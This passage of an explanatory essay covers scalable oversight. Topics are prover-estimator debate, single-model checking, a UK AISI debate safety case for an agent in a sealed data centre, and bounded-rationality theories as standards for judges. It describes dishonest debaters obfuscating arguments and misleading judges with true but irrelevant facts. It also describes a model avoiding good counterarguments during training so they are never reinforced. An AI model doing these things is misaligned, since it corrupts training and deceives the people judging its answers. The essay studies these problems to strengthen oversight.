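4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out what it implies about the original claim. If Alice said that Bob's earlier probability was too low or too high, she gains when the result lies on the side she named and loses when it lies on the other.
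5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. After d rounds, the human judge decides the last subclaim directly. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's decision.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The amount at stake grows in each round, so that a debater caught at the end can't offset the loss with earlier gains.

Suppose Alice's argument has four rounds with three subclaims each, which gives 81 steps at the bottom, and she wins only if all of them hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the whole claim is false and that the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the 81 steps. He then gives the step that Alice finally chooses an 80/81 chance of being true. If she bets that this is too low, she gains 1/81 when the step is true and loses 80/81 when it is false:

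80/81 × 1/81 − 1/81 × 80/81 = 0

So obfuscation earns Alice nothing on average. Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of steps because his estimates would otherwise contradict each other. If he said the whole claim was certainly false but treated the 81 steps as independent, he would imply a 37 per cent chance that all of them hold, and Alice could profit from the difference.

Now suppose that all 81 steps are true, Alice knows it, and Bob makes the same estimates. Alice bets that 80/81 is too low and gains 1/81 every time. If Bob had admitted at the start that she was right, he would have paid only the starting reward of 1/243, so he loses more by lying.

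Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this protocol in general. In the formulas, ρ measures how fragile the argument is, and η is a small margin:

- If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up and the argument is stable enough, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy that Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the probability that she answers the original question correctly. He needs only moderately more computing power than she does.

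An Alice who is right 70 per cent of the time therefore gets at most about 70 per cent of what the honest Alice is sure to get. A further theorem applies when training has reached a point where no change Alice makes would improve her result once Bob has made his best response. She then answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a small number. If ε is 1 per cent, that is more than 95 per cent. But the theorem requires that the conditions on her knowledge and on the argument's stability each fail on no more than ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, which in the example is about one in 24,300.

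### What stability requires

A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of coming out wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of coming out wrong. This must hold however the errors depend on each other.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose that 60 of 90 studies do. Critics would have to overturn 15 of those 60 to remove the majority. If they chose the 15 at random, each favourable study would have a one in four chance of being overturned, and the conclusion would certainly fail. The ratio of the two probabilities, ρ, is therefore 4, even though there are 90 studies.

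When every subclaim has to be true, by contrast, ρ equals q. An error in any one of three subclaims overturns the conclusion, so the three small risks can add up. This matters for training because the reward for honesty has to be large enough to detect. Random checking gives a signal of about 1/q^d, which is the 1/81 from the earlier calculation, and prover-estimator debate gives one of about 1/ρ^d. These are the same size when every subclaim must be true, so prover-estimator debate helps most when the conclusion can survive errors in some subclaims.

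The protocol is still safe when the condition fails. If the only argument Alice can find is unstable, she loses on average even when it is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Long mathematical proofs are an obvious example of arguments that would lose this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for claims about messier evidence.

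Another limit is the amount of computation Bob needs. He has to consider every combination of subclaims, and the bound on his computing power contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 512 for splits into three and about a billion for splits into ten. The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find him in some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also don't prove that the judge can tell who is right in each debate. The rewards favour correct answers on average, so a win for Alice doesn't certify her answer in that particular debate.

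The first version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. Three people who have since joined as authors found and fixed the error. The July 2026 revision measures errors in each subclaim separately, whereas the earlier definition used probabilities conditional on other subclaims. It is still unknown whether stability is necessary, and which of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

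### Checking with only one model

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which tells the truth. They show that a judge can sometimes use a single untrusted model instead. One condition is that the computation be robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share of the human answers change.

Suppose a result stays correct as long as no more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong. If more are wrong, 300 random checks will find at least one error with a probability of about 95 per cent, whether there are ten thousand answers or a million. Random checking was hopeless for an argument with a single flaw among N steps because that one error could change the conclusion.

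Random checks alone aren't enough, because the model could also give a false list of the questions used in the computation. In one version, Chen and colleagues make the model commit to its questions and answers at the start by sending a checksum, a short code computed from the whole list. The model must then prove that the list matches the code and follows from the instructions.

They also cover a case where the oracle has a simple algebraic form and the judge needs to ask it only one question. But they cite a proof that no method with a single prover can work for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer.

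Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that most of the voters share, whether the voters are people or copies of one model.

Robustness and stability are different conditions, but both favour arguments that still hold despite a few errors. A judge of an argument too long to read should therefore be more willing to trust a conclusion with several independent lines of support than one that depends on a long chain of steps.

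### The conditions for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a sketch of one based on debate. In the sketch, an AI company uses an agent for its own research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the agent gives advice but can't run code.

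The company would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- When they play that way, the system makes mistakes on no more than a small, known share of questions.
- This share doesn't grow during use, because training continues.
- Mistakes at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim depends on what UK AISI calls exploration guarantees. A model might avoid trying a good counterargument during training so that training never reinforces it. The reward would then appear to have reached its maximum when it hadn't. UK AISI lists several ideas for detecting this but says nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees. The second claim depends on a solution to obfuscated arguments, for which the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate and its stability assumption. The last claim holds only where each decision has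 low stakes, which is why the sketch is limited to research in a sealed data centre.

The second claim also requires that human judges, or a model that imitates them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they will actually see. The theorems mostly assume this, since they treat human judgement as the source of right answers. If most people share a false belief about some kind of bottom question, two excellent debaters will learn to predict that belief, and neither can gain by correcting it, so more debate wouldn't reveal the problem.

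UK AISI tries to reduce this risk by choosing questions on which it expects people to be less systematically biased, and it leaves out questions that involve value judgements. That would exclude the choice between saving the office worker's time and saving the night cleaner's, although Christiano designed amplification partly to learn such judgements. Even in this narrower setting, UK AISI doesn't think anyone can currently make a strong case from the sketch.

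### When checking facts makes the judge worse

A judge who can check a few facts may do worse than one who can't check any. This wouldn't happen to an ideal reasoner, who would give each check exactly the weight it deserves, but a real judge may give it too much. The dishonest debater can mention many true facts that have nothing to do with the question, such as the age of design B's trains, and a judge who confirms one of them may start to trust everything else that debater says. The check itself may also be unreliable, for example if a timetable doesn't mention a service and the judge takes this to mean that it doesn't run.

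Suppose each debater makes 20 claims. The honest debater's claims are all true, and the dishonest debater's are true except for one, on which the whole case depends. The judge checks one of a debater's claims at random, and the check always catches a false claim but wrongly rejects a true one 5 per cent of the time. An honest debater then fails the check 5 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 9.75 per cent of the time. If the judge checks equal numbers of honest and dishonest debaters, about a third of those who fail will be honest.

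Suppose the judge is 90 per cent sure, from the arguments alone, that one debater is honest, but the debater then fails the check. The judge's confidence should fall to about 82 per cent, so the verdict should stay the same. A judge who treats the failed check as proof of a lie will reverse the verdict, usually wrongly. In this example, that judge would have done better without the check.

The original game has some protection against this, because the debaters choose what the judge checks. They narrow their disagreement until it rests on one claim, so the result of the check bears directly on who is right. A judge who picks facts freely loses that direct link between the check and the dispute. Letting the debaters choose doesn't help if the judge misreads the evidence at the end. It also doesn't help when an argument is obfuscated, because the honest debater can't lead the judge to the claim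 that matters.

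## Which theories say how a limited reasoner ought to reason?

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, determines how far a fact check should change a judge's mind. Under expected utility theory, a reasoner should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Neither rule can be the standard for a judge, a debater or a model, because both assume logical omniscience, the ability to know everything that follows logically from what one already believes, including the factors of the 617-digit number.

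### A bet on a digit of pi

Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped build the modern theory of probability, raised this problem himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1967 draft in which he imagines a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

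Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give an exact version of the bet. One option pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Under the standard theory, a reasoner should compute the digit and then choose, which is almost certainly impossible in practice. If nobody can predict such digits better than a coin toss, the first option is worth about 0.5 and a sensible person takes the 0.6, a choice the standard theory doesn't support.

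The reason is a basic law of probability, that a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth holds whatever else one assumes. A perfect reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must be equally sure it is false, so the theory never permits the obvious answer of 10 per cent.

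The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But as Garrabrant and colleagues note, a bookmaker can construct one just by knowing a logical fact the other person doesn't, so only a logically omniscient person could avoid every Dutch book. For example, someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the 617-digit number is prime will lose to any bookmaker who has learned from the Miller-Rabin test that it isn't.

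Theorists have proposed several repairs. I. J. Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit but withholds some information, so that the bettor can be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without inconsistency. Bruno de Finetti suggested restricting probabilities to states of affairs that a finite procedure can verify. Others keep the old standard and measure how far a reasoner falls short of it. None of these proposals determines what odds the bettor should accept.

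A faster computer wouldn't solve the problem either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made two demands of any theory that assigns probabilities to statements. Its language should be rich enough for science, which requires arithmetic, and people should be able to access the probabilities, ideally by computing them. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these demands conflict. If every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, then "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic can't contain such a definition. If only provable statements need to have probability 1, arithmetic can define the probabilities, but no program can compute them.

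### Judging the procedure

Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, wanted a standard of rationality that people could meet with the information and computing power they have. Much of his work was about satisficing, in which a person sets a target and stops deliberating once an option meets it. A planner might accept the first transit design that carries 50,000 passengers a day within the budget, without looking for the best one.

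In 1976 Herbert Simon moved from judging choices to judging the procedures that produce them. He called behaviour procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Later writers extended this to beliefs. *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, a philosophical paper on the rationality of inquiry, distinguishes two readings of this idea. On the indirect reading, a belief is rational if the inquiry that produced it was rational. On the direct reading, people can assess the inquiry and the belief separately and may reach different verdicts.

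The paper argues for the direct reading with two cases. Gertrude, who runs security for a large shop, has seventeen hours of video of a suspected thief. After one hour the evidence is overwhelming, but she watches the other sixteen anyway. Her belief is rational, but her further inquiry was a waste of time. Loeb wonders whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts he thinks of all point to Mainz, so he stops there and concludes that it does. That is a rational way to inquire into a question of mild curiosity, but his belief doesn't fit his total evidence, because everything he knows, taken together, favours Lübeck.

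If the direct reading is right, approving a procedure isn't the same as approving a particular answer it gave. This matters for amplification because the overseer may know a lot about how the tree works but very little about the question.

Simon's definition also depends on what counts as appropriate. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) says that his work described many real decision-makers well but produced no general framework for how they should decide. Their alternative, bounded optimality, assesses whole programs. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program within the same limits would do better in the same circumstances. A chess program that must move within a minute could qualify even if it sometimes missed a win.

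This gives a clear standard, but someone has to find the best program. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this moves the hard decision from the agent to its designer, who is a limited reasoner too.

### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues don't require a reasoner to be immune to every Dutch book, only that nobody should be able to make unlimited money from it with a strategy that a computer can work out quickly. They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices and must buy and sell at them. A price of 30 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 30 per cent.

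Four definitions make this precise:

- A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. P_n(φ) is the price of statement φ on day n.
- A deductive process slowly reveals theorems. On day n, for example, it might have revealed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader looks at the prices and places orders. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must change smoothly as prices change, which also keeps statements about their own price from causing a paradox.
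- A plausible world on day n is any way of calling statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems revealed so far.

Let T₁, …, T_n be a trader's orders up to day n, and let W(T₁ + … + T_n) be what its shares and cash would be worth in world W. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day and every plausible world, are bounded below but not above, meaning that it can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. A market that no efficiently computable trader exploits meets the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

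Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for remote digits of π, when about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sells a share receives 30 cents and pays out $1 if the digit is a 7, for an average profit of about 20 cents. The first 1,000 decimal digits of π contain 95 sevens, so selling one share on each digit would have brought in $300 and cost $95.

To limit the risk, the trader can sell one share at a time and wait for the deductive process to reveal the digit before selling another. It will lose money during a run of sevens, but if sevens keep turning up at a rate of one in ten, its losses stay bounded and its profit eventually rises past any limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore can't keep charging 30 cents. It can't keep charging 5 cents either, because a buyer would make about 5 cents a share. Unless a quick method can predict the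 digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process reveals "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a simpler market, which paid out only on proof, would price provability. Because Garrabrant and colleagues instead value shares in plausible worlds, even a statement that provably has no proof can have a probability above zero, and the prices of a statement and its negation add up to $1.

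### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process, and they describe one. Each day it works roughly as follows:

1. It takes a growing number of traders into account and gives each a budget. If a trade could push a trader's losses past its budget, the algorithm shrinks the trade. Suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and could already be down $4 in some plausible world. If it places an order that could lose another $12 in that world, the algorithm halves the order, so that it can lose only the remaining $6.
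2. It combines all the trades into those of a single large trading firm. The firm's design ensures that if any efficiently computable trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.
3. It searches for prices at which the firm has almost nothing to gain.

Suppose the firm buys shares in "this digit is a 7" below 10 cents and sells them above, in larger amounts the further the price is from 10 cents. At exactly 10 cents it does neither, so the price is set there. If the firm would buy at every price below $1, the price is set at $1, where buying can't make a profit. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the statements at once, provided the firm's orders change smoothly with the prices.

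The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until one is close enough. The firm's trades on day n can then gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Its total gain through day n is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which is less than $1. The firm therefore can't exploit the market, and neither can any of the traders.

### What follows from the criterion

Many properties of good reasoning follow from this requirement. Each price converges to a final value, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying when it was low and selling when it was high. The final prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable statement at 0.

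A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to confirm each case is to run the program, which may take vastly longer than n days for input n. Since a computer can quickly write down the statement "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2", the inductor gives that statement a probability close to 1 by day n, for large enough n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Ramanujan. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy had reason to believe later ones whose proofs were far beyond him.

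But this theorem is about sequences in which every statement has a proof, however long. It doesn't help with the earlier worry about a prover that is reliable only where people can check.

Another result is about self-trust. Conditional on the market later giving a statement a probability above 95 per cent, its current probability for that statement should already be about 95 per cent or more, because the later probability will rest on more reasoning. This resembles Christiano's dominance condition, with the reasoner's future self in place of the overseer.

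*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Its example is an agent that has to estimate, while the search for a proof is still going on, whether another program will cooperate with it.

### From beliefs to choices

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, including decisions about what to think about. Adding the rule "maximise expected utility" isn't enough, because an agent would then need sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took options it won't take. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at rewards the agent actually receives.

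Their agent faces a series of decision problems, each a finite set of options. In round t it chooses an option, estimates the reward as e_t, and receives a reward r_t, both between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are rival policies. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, h_t. The list might contain every policy that a computer can run within some time limit.

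The agent does not overestimate if, for every ε > 0, there is a round after which

(1/T) × [(e₁ − r₁) + … + (e_T − r_T)] ≤ ε

for every later round T. In the long run, then, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards. The other condition, coverage, needs three definitions:

- The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent estimates, so h_t > e_t.
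- A test set is a set of rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended.
- The hypothesis's record is the sum of r_t − h_t over the rounds in its test set.

The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or if the hypothesis's record, checked only in the rounds when the agent rejects it, falls towards minus infinity. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis on its list. A BRIA may keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects to get, but only if it has kept testing the hypothesis and found that it falls short of what it promises.

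The bet on π illustrates these conditions. In round t, the agent chooses between a payment equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of π and a guaranteed payment x_t, which varies by round. Suppose the digits are unpredictable, so they pay 0.5 on average.

| Hypothesis | Promise | Likely record after 100 tests | Likely record after 10,000 tests | Can the agent keep rejecting it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the payment | x_t | 0 | 0 | No |
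| Take the digit | 0.49 | +1 | +100 | No |
| Take the digit | 0.9 | −40 | −4,000 | Yes |

The first two rows imply that, after some point, the agent's estimate must always be at least x_t and at least 0.49. The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit its estimate is at least x_t or 0.5, whichever is higher. Since it doesn't overestimate, it must earn that much on average. It can do so only if it learns to almost always take the digit when x_t is below 0.5 and the payment when x_t is above 0.5, as when it is offered 0.6.

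Oesterheld and colleagues show that unlucky testing would mislead an agent that dropped the promises and followed whichever policy had earned the most. Suppose policy A always takes the largest reward available, while policy B takes the smallest reward above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests A only when the choice is between 0.3 and 0.4, and B only when it is between 0.6 and 0.9, A earns 0.4 and B earns 0.6. B looks better, though A would have earned 0.9 in B's rounds. If A's choices also come with a promised reward, A always delivers it, and the agent can't justify rejecting A.

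### What the theory proves

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computers can meet the criterion. If a computer can list the hypotheses, and each needs a number of steps of order g(t) in round t, then some algorithm meets the criterion for all of them in a number of steps of order g(t)q(t), where q can grow arbitrarily slowly. The agent needs more computation than its hypotheses because otherwise one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and predict the maximum reward. The agent would then reject that hypothesis repeatedly without ever testing it.

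The algorithm is an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise more reward than they earn run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so even one with a terrible record keeps getting another chance.

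Two further theorems give lower bounds on a BRIA's average reward. If some option always pays at least L_t, and a quick method can identify the option and compute L_t, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the average of L_t. This protects the agent from schemes to extract its money. The same bound holds, with μ_t in place of L_t, for an option whose payoffs average μ_t and look random to anyone with the agent's computing power.

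The criterion still permits very different behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues consider two BRIAs that repeatedly play a game against each other. Their play can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two BRIAs playing it may learn to cooperate, though the criterion doesn't require them to.

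### How long is the long run?

| Theory | What it requires | What it guarantees | Computing cost | One answer at a finite time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with ordinary probability | Beliefs that obey the laws of probability, and the option with the highest expected value | No Dutch books | More than any computer has | A probability of exactly 0 or 1 for any provable or refutable statement |
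| Simon's procedural rationality | Appropriate deliberation | Nothing in general; satisficing meets a preset target | Whatever the person can afford | Assesses the deliberation, once someone has said what is appropriate |
| Bounded optimality | The best program within given limits | No program within those limits does better | Low to run, but the program may be very hard to find | Assesses the program as a whole |
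| Logical induction | No efficiently computable trader exploits the prices | Coherent beliefs in the limit; learns any quickly computable pattern of theorems | Computable, but very inefficient | Nothing |
| Bounded inductive rationality | No overestimation, and coverage of every hypothesis | Long-run rewards at least as high as those of options with known or random-looking payoffs | Slightly more than the hypotheses it covers | Nothing |

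The last two theories come closest to a standard of reasoning for machines, but neither provides a way to judge a single answer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days. A market could therefore price every claim of the form "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for a million days before correcting itself. Someone who sold one share a day would make about $200,000, but the market would still meet the criterion because that profit is bounded. A BRIA could likewise choose badly for a million rounds, provided that it did well enough afterwards.

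The wait can be very long in the auction. In one version that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis number i on the list receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis always recommends an option worth 0.5 and promises 0.5, the tenth recommends an option worth 0.6 and promises 0.6, and the others promise nothing. The tenth must accumulate more than 0.5 in allowance before it can win its first auction, which takes more than 10²¹ rounds. Replacing n with its square root cuts the wait to several hundred rounds, but it raises the proof's limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds from about 0.012 to 0.10. Both versions satisfy the criterion, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

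We can't solve this problem by adding a program that always reports how close each of a logical inductor's prices is to its final value, because no such program can exist. If one did, we could run the inductor until any given price was as close to its final value as we liked, and so compute the final prices. But the final prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1 and every refutable statement a probability of 0, and no program can compute probabilities like that for arithmetic.

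Oesterheld and colleagues also say that no theory could give people practical guidance on what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). One difficulty is that any single question has a very short program that gets it right by printing the correct answer. Limits on computing power therefore can't show that 50 per cent was the best anyone could do on a single question, only on a long series of questions that no short program answers correctly.

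Even a long record of predictions can mislead. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each cluster is tied to a remote digit of π, and all its statements are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each statement a probability of 50 per cent. If the cluster of a billion turns out to be true, at least 90 per cent of all the statements up to the end of that cluster are true. The reasoner then looks badly calibrated, although no quick method would have done better.

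*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) states that, to be more useful, logical induction would need upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and workable estimates of how much computation a task takes. Without such estimates, an overseer can't tell whether a reasoner that has run for a million days has run long enough to learn the pattern that a particular answer depends on.

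## What could a judge certify after being shown such a theory?

A theory that can't establish whether a particular answer is right may still help a judge, because it gives the model and its critics an agreed standard for their arguments. When a critic calls an inference weak, the judge can compare it with a written rule instead of relying only on intuition.

### From a theory to a ruling

The procedure would have four steps:

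1. The judge studies a theory of bounded rationality, along with examples and the reasons for accepting it.
2. The model presents its answer as an application of the theory. For each step, it names the rule it relied on and gives the evidence that the rule requires.
3. A critic looks for places where the model broke the rules, and earns a reward for each departure that the judge upholds.
4. The judge rules on each alleged departure. If none stands, the judge accepts that the model reasoned as the theory requires, as far as the critic could tell.

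Nobody appears to have published this proposal in full, and this version combines parts from several sources. The critic and the rulings come from debate. UK AISI lists "good human input" among the things debate needs, and a judge with a good theory might provide it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that people may answer more accurately when asked which of two options they prefer in light of a particular argument than when asked only for their preference. A theory could be part of that argument. But the article adds that nobody knows how methods that learn from people's reasoning would behave with real people.

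In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai asked Christiano whether people first had to develop a better theory than expected utility theory, so that the overseer could keep it in mind during training. Dai thought that expected utility theory lacked things amplification would need, such as a way to represent how a person's values might change. Christiano expected the system to manage without a better theory.

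*Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, by Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, reports an experiment that resembles the third step. Six language models answered as helpful assistants and then criticised their own answers using legal, ethical and psychological theories. The effect depended strongly on the task. This is weak evidence about whether a theory would improve a human judge's rulings, because each model was its own critic and the theories weren't about limited reasoners.

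Suppose the judge is shown the theory of bounded inductive rationality, under which an agent needs failed tests to justify rejecting a more promising policy. A model that advises cities recommends transit design A and estimates a reward of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rival policy, which follows a panel of engineers, recommends design B with a promised reward of 0.9. The model's stated reason for rejecting the rival policy is that it tested the panel's advice 50 times and earned 0.6 on average, a total shortfall of 15.

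The critic replies that in 20 of those 50 cases the model didn't do what the panel recommended, so those 20 don't count as tests. In the other 30, the panel's advice earned 0.88 on average, and the total shortfall was only 0.6.

The judge can settle this dispute by comparing what the panel recommended with what the model chose, without knowing anything about transit. Deciding whether a shortfall of 0.6 after 30 tests justifies rejecting the panel is harder, because the theory sets no threshold for a finite number of tests. The judge would need an additional rule, such as a minimum shortfall, chosen on practical grounds.

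### Two hundred claims

A betting test, like the one in logical induction, is easier to apply. Suppose a model has rated 200 claims at 0.9, and 150 of them have proved true. A critic could have bet against each claim by selling, for 90 cents, a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. The critic would have gained 90 cents on each of the 50 false claims and lost 10 cents on each of the 150 true ones:

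50 × 0.90 − 150 × 0.10 = 45 − 15 = 30

This is $30 in all, or 15 cents a claim. The judge doesn't need to understand any of the claims to see that the model was overconfident. If the claims were independent and each had a 0.9 probability of being true, the chance of 50 or more being false would be less than one in 100 million.

The judge needs to know whether the claims are independent. If they came in 20 groups of ten, and the claims in each group were either all true or all false, five false groups would give the same result. The chance of five or more false groups is about 4 per cent, so the result would be much weaker evidence against the model.

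Now the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a new claim, that design A will attract more passengers than design B. The record is a reason to lower this to about 0.75, but only if the new claim resembles the old ones. Suppose 95 of the 100 old claims about costs were true, but only 55 of the 100 about passengers. Then 0.75 would be too low for a claim about costs and too high for a claim about passengers, such as the new one.

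Both theories allow for specialists. In a podcast interview, Daniel Filan and Caspar Oesterheld discussed how traders in logical induction can specialise in questions they know about. A hypothesis in bounded inductive rationality can likewise bid on only one kind of decision out of thousands. A critic who bet only against the claims about passengers would have gained $35, and the judge would have had a reason to lower the new probability to 0.55.

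The critic could divide the claims further, into those about buses, small cities, or winter evenings. Each division makes the remaining claims more like the new one but leaves fewer of them. Eventually only the new claim is left, and it has no record. So the bets test how well the model rates claims over some range of questions, but they can't show whether this particular claim is true.

A good record has the same limitation. If the model had rated all 200 claims at 0.75, a critic who bet against every one would have gained nothing, even though the model hadn't distinguished between them. But a critic who could tell the two kinds of claim apart would have gained 20 cents a claim by buying shares in those about costs and selling shares in those about passengers.

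Advice is harder to test than predictions. Oesterheld told Filan that he can ignore someone's predictions and still check whether they come true, but if he ignores advice to exercise more, he never learns whether it was good. Similarly, a city that builds design A never finds out how design B would have done, so no one can settle the critic's bet that B was better.

### One decision and the long run

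A model can follow the theory perfectly and still give a terrible answer. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that, because his auction keeps giving every hypothesis another chance, an agent with a disastrous hypothesis on its list will make the disastrous decision from time to time. Even if it faces the same simple question every day, it will give each wrong answer infinitely often, though wrong answers will make up a shrinking share of the total. If the model recommends an absurd design because the hypothesis favoring it won the auction, the critic will find no departure from the theory.

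The judge could respond by asking for a guarantee that covers a stated number of decisions. In the slower version of the auction described earlier, the proof limits average overestimation over 1,000 rounds to about 0.012. A judge could certify that the model stays within this limit. The agent could still promise the maximum reward and earn nothing in 12 of the 1,000 rounds if its estimates were exactly right in all the others. Such a guarantee may be acceptable for 1,000 bus timetables that a city can change next month, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to dig one tunnel.

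### Two theories, two verdicts

The judge also has to decide whether to believe the theory. Experts disagree about this, and the judge could rule opposite ways on the same choice depending on which expert's theory they accept.

One rival standard is regret minimisation. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done by following the best of a fixed set of experts from the start, and the standard requires average regret to shrink to zero. Oesterheld described to Filan a case in which he thinks this standard gives the wrong result. An agent must choose between two boxes. Before filling them, someone works out the probability that the agent will choose the left box. They put a million dollars in each box for every percentage point, then add one more dollar to the right box.

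An agent that always takes the left box gets $100 million each time. But the right box contains a dollar more, so the agent has regret. To minimise regret, it must learn to always take the right box, which will then contain one dollar.

Oesterheld thinks the agent should take the left box, and he developed his own theory partly because of cases like this. He grants that the example is far-fetched, but agents that predict each other are common in game theory. Two judges could apply their theories correctly and disagree about which box the agent should take. One trained in regret minimisation would uphold a complaint against an agent that took the left box, and one trained in Oesterheld's theory would uphold a complaint against an agent that kept taking the right box.

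Expected utility theory is open to dispute too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that advanced AI systems will follow it, even though people often violate it. The paper also challenges the idea that a utility function can represent people's preferences, partly because some values can't be compared on a single scale.

One advantage of the proposal is that people have to judge the theory only once. They can take years over it, consult specialists and try it on cases where they are confident of the answer, as Oesterheld does with the boxes. Nobody could give every answer from a model that much attention, so a bad theory should be easier to catch than a bad answer. But if a mistake in the theory survives, it will affect every ruling. Adding critics won't help, because they are rewarded only for finding departures from the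 theory.

### Learning normativity

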